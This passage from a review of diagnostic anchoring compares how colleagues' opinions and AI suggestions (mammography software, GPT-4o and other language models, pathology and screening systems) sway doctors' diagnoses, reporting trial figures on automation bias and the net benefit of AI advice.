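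Hospitals can supply this information without the first doctor's diagnosis, as the McMaster group's advice to separate evidence from inference implies. Doing so is harder with earlier scans. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* describes a 71-year-old man with a small nodule in his lung after surgery for colon cancer. The radiologist compared each scan only with the one before and reported no change. Comparing all the scans showed that the nodule was slowly growing, and it turned out to be a metastasis. Radiologists can make mistakes by ignoring a patient's earlier records as well as by trusting them too much.

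Kerr and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the second doctor reads the case blind, then discusses it with the first doctor if they disagree. *Let us talk about mistakes* similarly advises radiologists to interpret images themselves before reading anyone else's report. Most of the dermatopathologists in Kerr and colleagues' study said they already looked at the slides before reading the first opinion, but read that opinion before settling on a diagnosis. The main change would be to write down their own diagnosis before reading their colleague's. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether the two opinions were independent.

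Committing to a diagnosis first can also bias a doctor, because people who have already made an estimate tend to give advice too little weight. The doctor might then defend a written diagnosis against a better one. The discussion helps by giving each doctor the other's reasons, and someone else can decide if the two doctors still disagree.

Extra disagreements also take time to settle. In the English data, readers disagreed about 3.57 per cent of women when the second reader was blinded and 3.37 per cent otherwise. The United Kingdom carries out more than two million screening examinations a year. If blinding caused the whole difference, introducing it everywhere would send at most about 4,000 more cases a year to a third reader. That is a modest amount of extra work if blinding prevents even a small share of the unnecessary recalls.

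## When the other opinion comes from software

Experiments with software test the same effect as experiments with colleagues' opinions, sometimes with better controls. Researchers can choose which diagnosis a computer displays and when, but they can seldom control what a real colleague concludes. Following a machine's output when one's own reading of the evidence would have been better is called automation bias.

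### A list of possibilities before the doctor forms a view

An early suggestion does not necessarily narrow a doctor's thinking. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) reasoned in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* that, because general practitioners form their first ideas so quickly, a computer should offer alternatives before they start to test those ideas.

In one study, 297 GPs diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. In each case, a disease more common than the correct one could explain some of the symptoms. One group worked unaided. Another first read a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, which always included the right one. A third group gave a diagnosis and then saw which possibilities their questions had not yet ruled out.

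GPs who saw the list early were right in 69 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for those who worked unaided (odds ratio 1.31, interval 1.03 to 1.66), or about one more correct diagnosis for every 17 patients. GPs who saw the list late were right in 65 per cent of cases, not significantly more than those with no list. This fits the idea that doctors hold on to a diagnosis once they have given it, but it does not establish that early suggestions work better than late ones. If the early and late averages are treated as independent, the interval for the difference runs from about 1 point worse with the early list to 9 points better.

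A list of 17 diagnoses in random order also gives a doctor little to anchor on. The trial shows that software can lead doctors to consider more diagnoses, but it doesn't show what happens when the software offers a single, wrong diagnosis.

### Wrong ratings on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a single suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

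| Radiologists | Correct when the suggested rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. However, the radiologists never rated the mammograms unaided, so the gaps in performance combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. Sánchez also points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make.

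Later experiments have added an unaided reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one that Yan Chen and colleagues published in July 2026. Ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. For cancers that the system missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 to 39 per cent, apparently because the absence of a mark reassured them.

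With the system's help, readers cleared 39 per cent of the healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, up from 21 per cent unaided, whereas anchoring would predict a fall. This may be because each mark came with a score out of 100, and a low score can reassure readers. On one normal mammogram with scores of 35, 35 and 10, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. Everyone read unaided first, though, so the order of the sessions could explain some of these changes.

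False alarms misled inexperienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. These readers considered the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the software marked an aneurysm that was not there. Very experienced readers considered it unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the false alarm. The study had only nine readers, but the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also reports that experts are less susceptible to wrong advice from AI.

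### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can offer a full diagnosis with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the doctors chose to consult the model.

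Doctors who received flawed recommendations in three of six cases put the right diagnosis first 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for doctors who received only unaltered ones. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole gap came from the other three cases, where the difference would be about 29 percentage points, twice the overall gap.

This 29-point difference is close to the 30 points by which a family physician's wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy among doctors in the simulated heart attack. But the comparison group in that trial heard no diagnosis, while the one here received good advice. Part of the difference therefore comes from good advice helping the comparison group, and the errors themselves probably reduced accuracy by less than 29 points. This trial also cannot show whether the course helped because, as Sánchez notes, every participant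 had taken it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from 2026, tested a remedy on 72 trained physicians. They all used ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light that combined the ratings of three other models. This half scored significantly higher, which suggests that doctors can use information about an opinion's reliability when they have it. The result does not mean that they became less prone to automation bias, because the traffic light gave them new evidence about which recommendations to distrust.

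### Before or after the doctor's own opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, varied the order in which physicians and software gave their opinions, and inserted no errors. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Twenty-seven saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical websites, and could revise their answers after seeing the analysis.

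| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the model's analysis | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after revising | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the model's analysis first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The difference of about 3 points between the two orders could easily be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

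Seeing the model's opinion first did not lower the physicians' scores, but they may still have been anchored. The model was better at these cases than they were, so a pull towards its opinion would usually have improved their answers. The trial therefore shows only that an early opinion from a good source does no obvious harm on average. Detecting anchoring would require looking separately at the cases the model got wrong.

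The physicians' opinions also influenced the model, even though the instructions called for an independent analysis. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's output then included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the model went first. The remedy, as with a colleague, is for the doctor to answer first but share only the facts of the case.

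Doctors can also make too little use of a model. Sánchez describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked on cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with access and 74 per cent without, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and credit their larger gains to a design that compared the physician's opinion with the model's and criticised both. This is plausible, but their physicians were also more used to AI. Only 8 per cent had never used generative AI, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier trial.

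Answering before seeing the software's estimate does not remove its influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with an AI estimate. The AI's number influenced their answers moderately, and more strongly under time pressure. Röseler and colleagues found no effect of time pressure with ordinary anchors, but a pathologist in a hurry has good reason to rely more on advice that is usually sound.

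In a real consultation, software may make suggestions while the doctor is still asking questions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The software produced suggestions every time but displayed them only in randomly chosen consultations. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the display and 62.3 per cent without it.

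The hidden suggestions are a useful comparison because they show how often doctors and the software make the same mistake independently. When the software's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8 per cent of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8 per cent if it was hidden. Most of the matches would therefore have happened anyway. The difference of 17 percentage points is a fair estimate of the software's influence, but it is imprecise and could be due to chance (p = 0.09). One of the study's authors works for the company that makes the software.

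### Harm from a wrong suggestion and the net effect

Experiments in which a third or half of the suggestions are wrong can show that wrong advice does harm, but the net effect also depends on how often the software is right, as it does with a colleague's opinion. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that can be used to calculate the net effect. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

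The published counts imply that the model was right for 644 of the 736 answers, or 87.5 per cent.

| | Model right (644) | Model wrong (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician changed from wrong to right | 110 | 0 |
| Physician changed from right to wrong | 6 | 17 |
| Net change in accuracy | +16.1 points | −18.5 points |

A wrong answer from the model thus did slightly more harm than a right one did good, but right answers were seven times as common. For van den Berge and colleagues' residents, gains and losses balanced when a share *p* of about 0.70 of the suggestions were right. Here they balance when

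16.1*p* = 18.5(1 − *p*)

which gives a *p* of about 0.53. Both figures are rough, since a less accurate model would make different mistakes and physicians might come to trust it less.

Physicians in this study also showed the familiar tendency to give advice too little weight, and it led to more wrong answers than automation bias did. They kept a wrong answer 61 times when the model had the right one, and gave up a right answer 17 times when the model was wrong. They would have scored 87.5 per cent if they had adopted every answer from the model.

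The sources seemed to make wrong answers more convincing. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. But the physicians judged the sources after seeing the model's answer, and those already inclined to accept it may have been more likely to think the sources supported it. A randomised comparison of answers with and without sources would test whether the sources caused the difference.

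Counting how often doctors agree with a wrong suggestion can greatly exaggerate the harm from automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI. In about 120 readings where the displayed prediction was wrong, their final diagnosis matched it 93 times. In 81 of those 93 readings, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and only 12 diagnoses had changed from right to wrong. Across all 5,264 readings with AI, 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right and 32 became worse.

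The benefit also depends on how much the doctor already knows. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and the gain was much smaller when the lists were biased.

The best evidence on the net effect in practice comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the standard group, with cancers diagnosed between screenings counted as missed. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of healthy women correctly received a negative result.

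Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. Sánchez gives the rates as 6.4 per thousand women with AI and 5.0 without. Cancers diagnosed between screenings fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per thousand, a difference that could be due to chance. The radiologists found the extra cancers at screening without raising more false alarms. Some of those cancers might never have caused illness, but the trial did not measure how many.

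The trial compared two ways of organising screening, so it did not measure anchoring. The AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, and it also helped them detect cancers. Nobody recorded what the same radiologists would have concluded without its help. They may have overlooked some cancers because the system did not mark them, as Chen's readers did, and still have found more overall because it helped them find many others.

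### Compared with the pull of a colleague

The fairest comparison between software and a colleague keeps the advice the same and changes only its stated source. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) did this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

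Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points compared with right advice among the radiologists, and by about 38 among the others. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but they still followed it.

Gaube and colleagues also conclude that some physicians are consistently susceptible to wrong advice, since 28 per cent of the radiologists misjudged both cases that came with wrong advice, while another 28 per cent got both right. These figures are weak evidence of a lasting difference between physicians. The radiologists as a group got about half of these cases right, and if each had had an even chance on every case, 25 per cent would have got both wrong and 25 per cent both right.

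In a follow-up study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians received only correct advice and were more accurate when they thought it came from AI. They never saw the supposed AI make a mistake, which may have made them more willing to trust it.

Real AI readings may be easier to reject than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed first readings by either an AI system or one of five colleagues. Their odds of overturning a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. But the AI and the colleagues made different mistakes, and the AI's may have been more obvious.

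Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, found the opposite when 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed treatment for sepsis. Fluid prescriptions shifted by an average of 90 millilitres an hour when doctors saw an AI system's dose, and by 70 when they saw what other doctors had prescribed. However, the AI's doses differed from the colleagues' doses, so the larger shift may only mean that the AI's doses were further from what the doctors would have chosen on their own. Dividing each shift by that distance, as the weight of advice does, would have made the comparison fairer.
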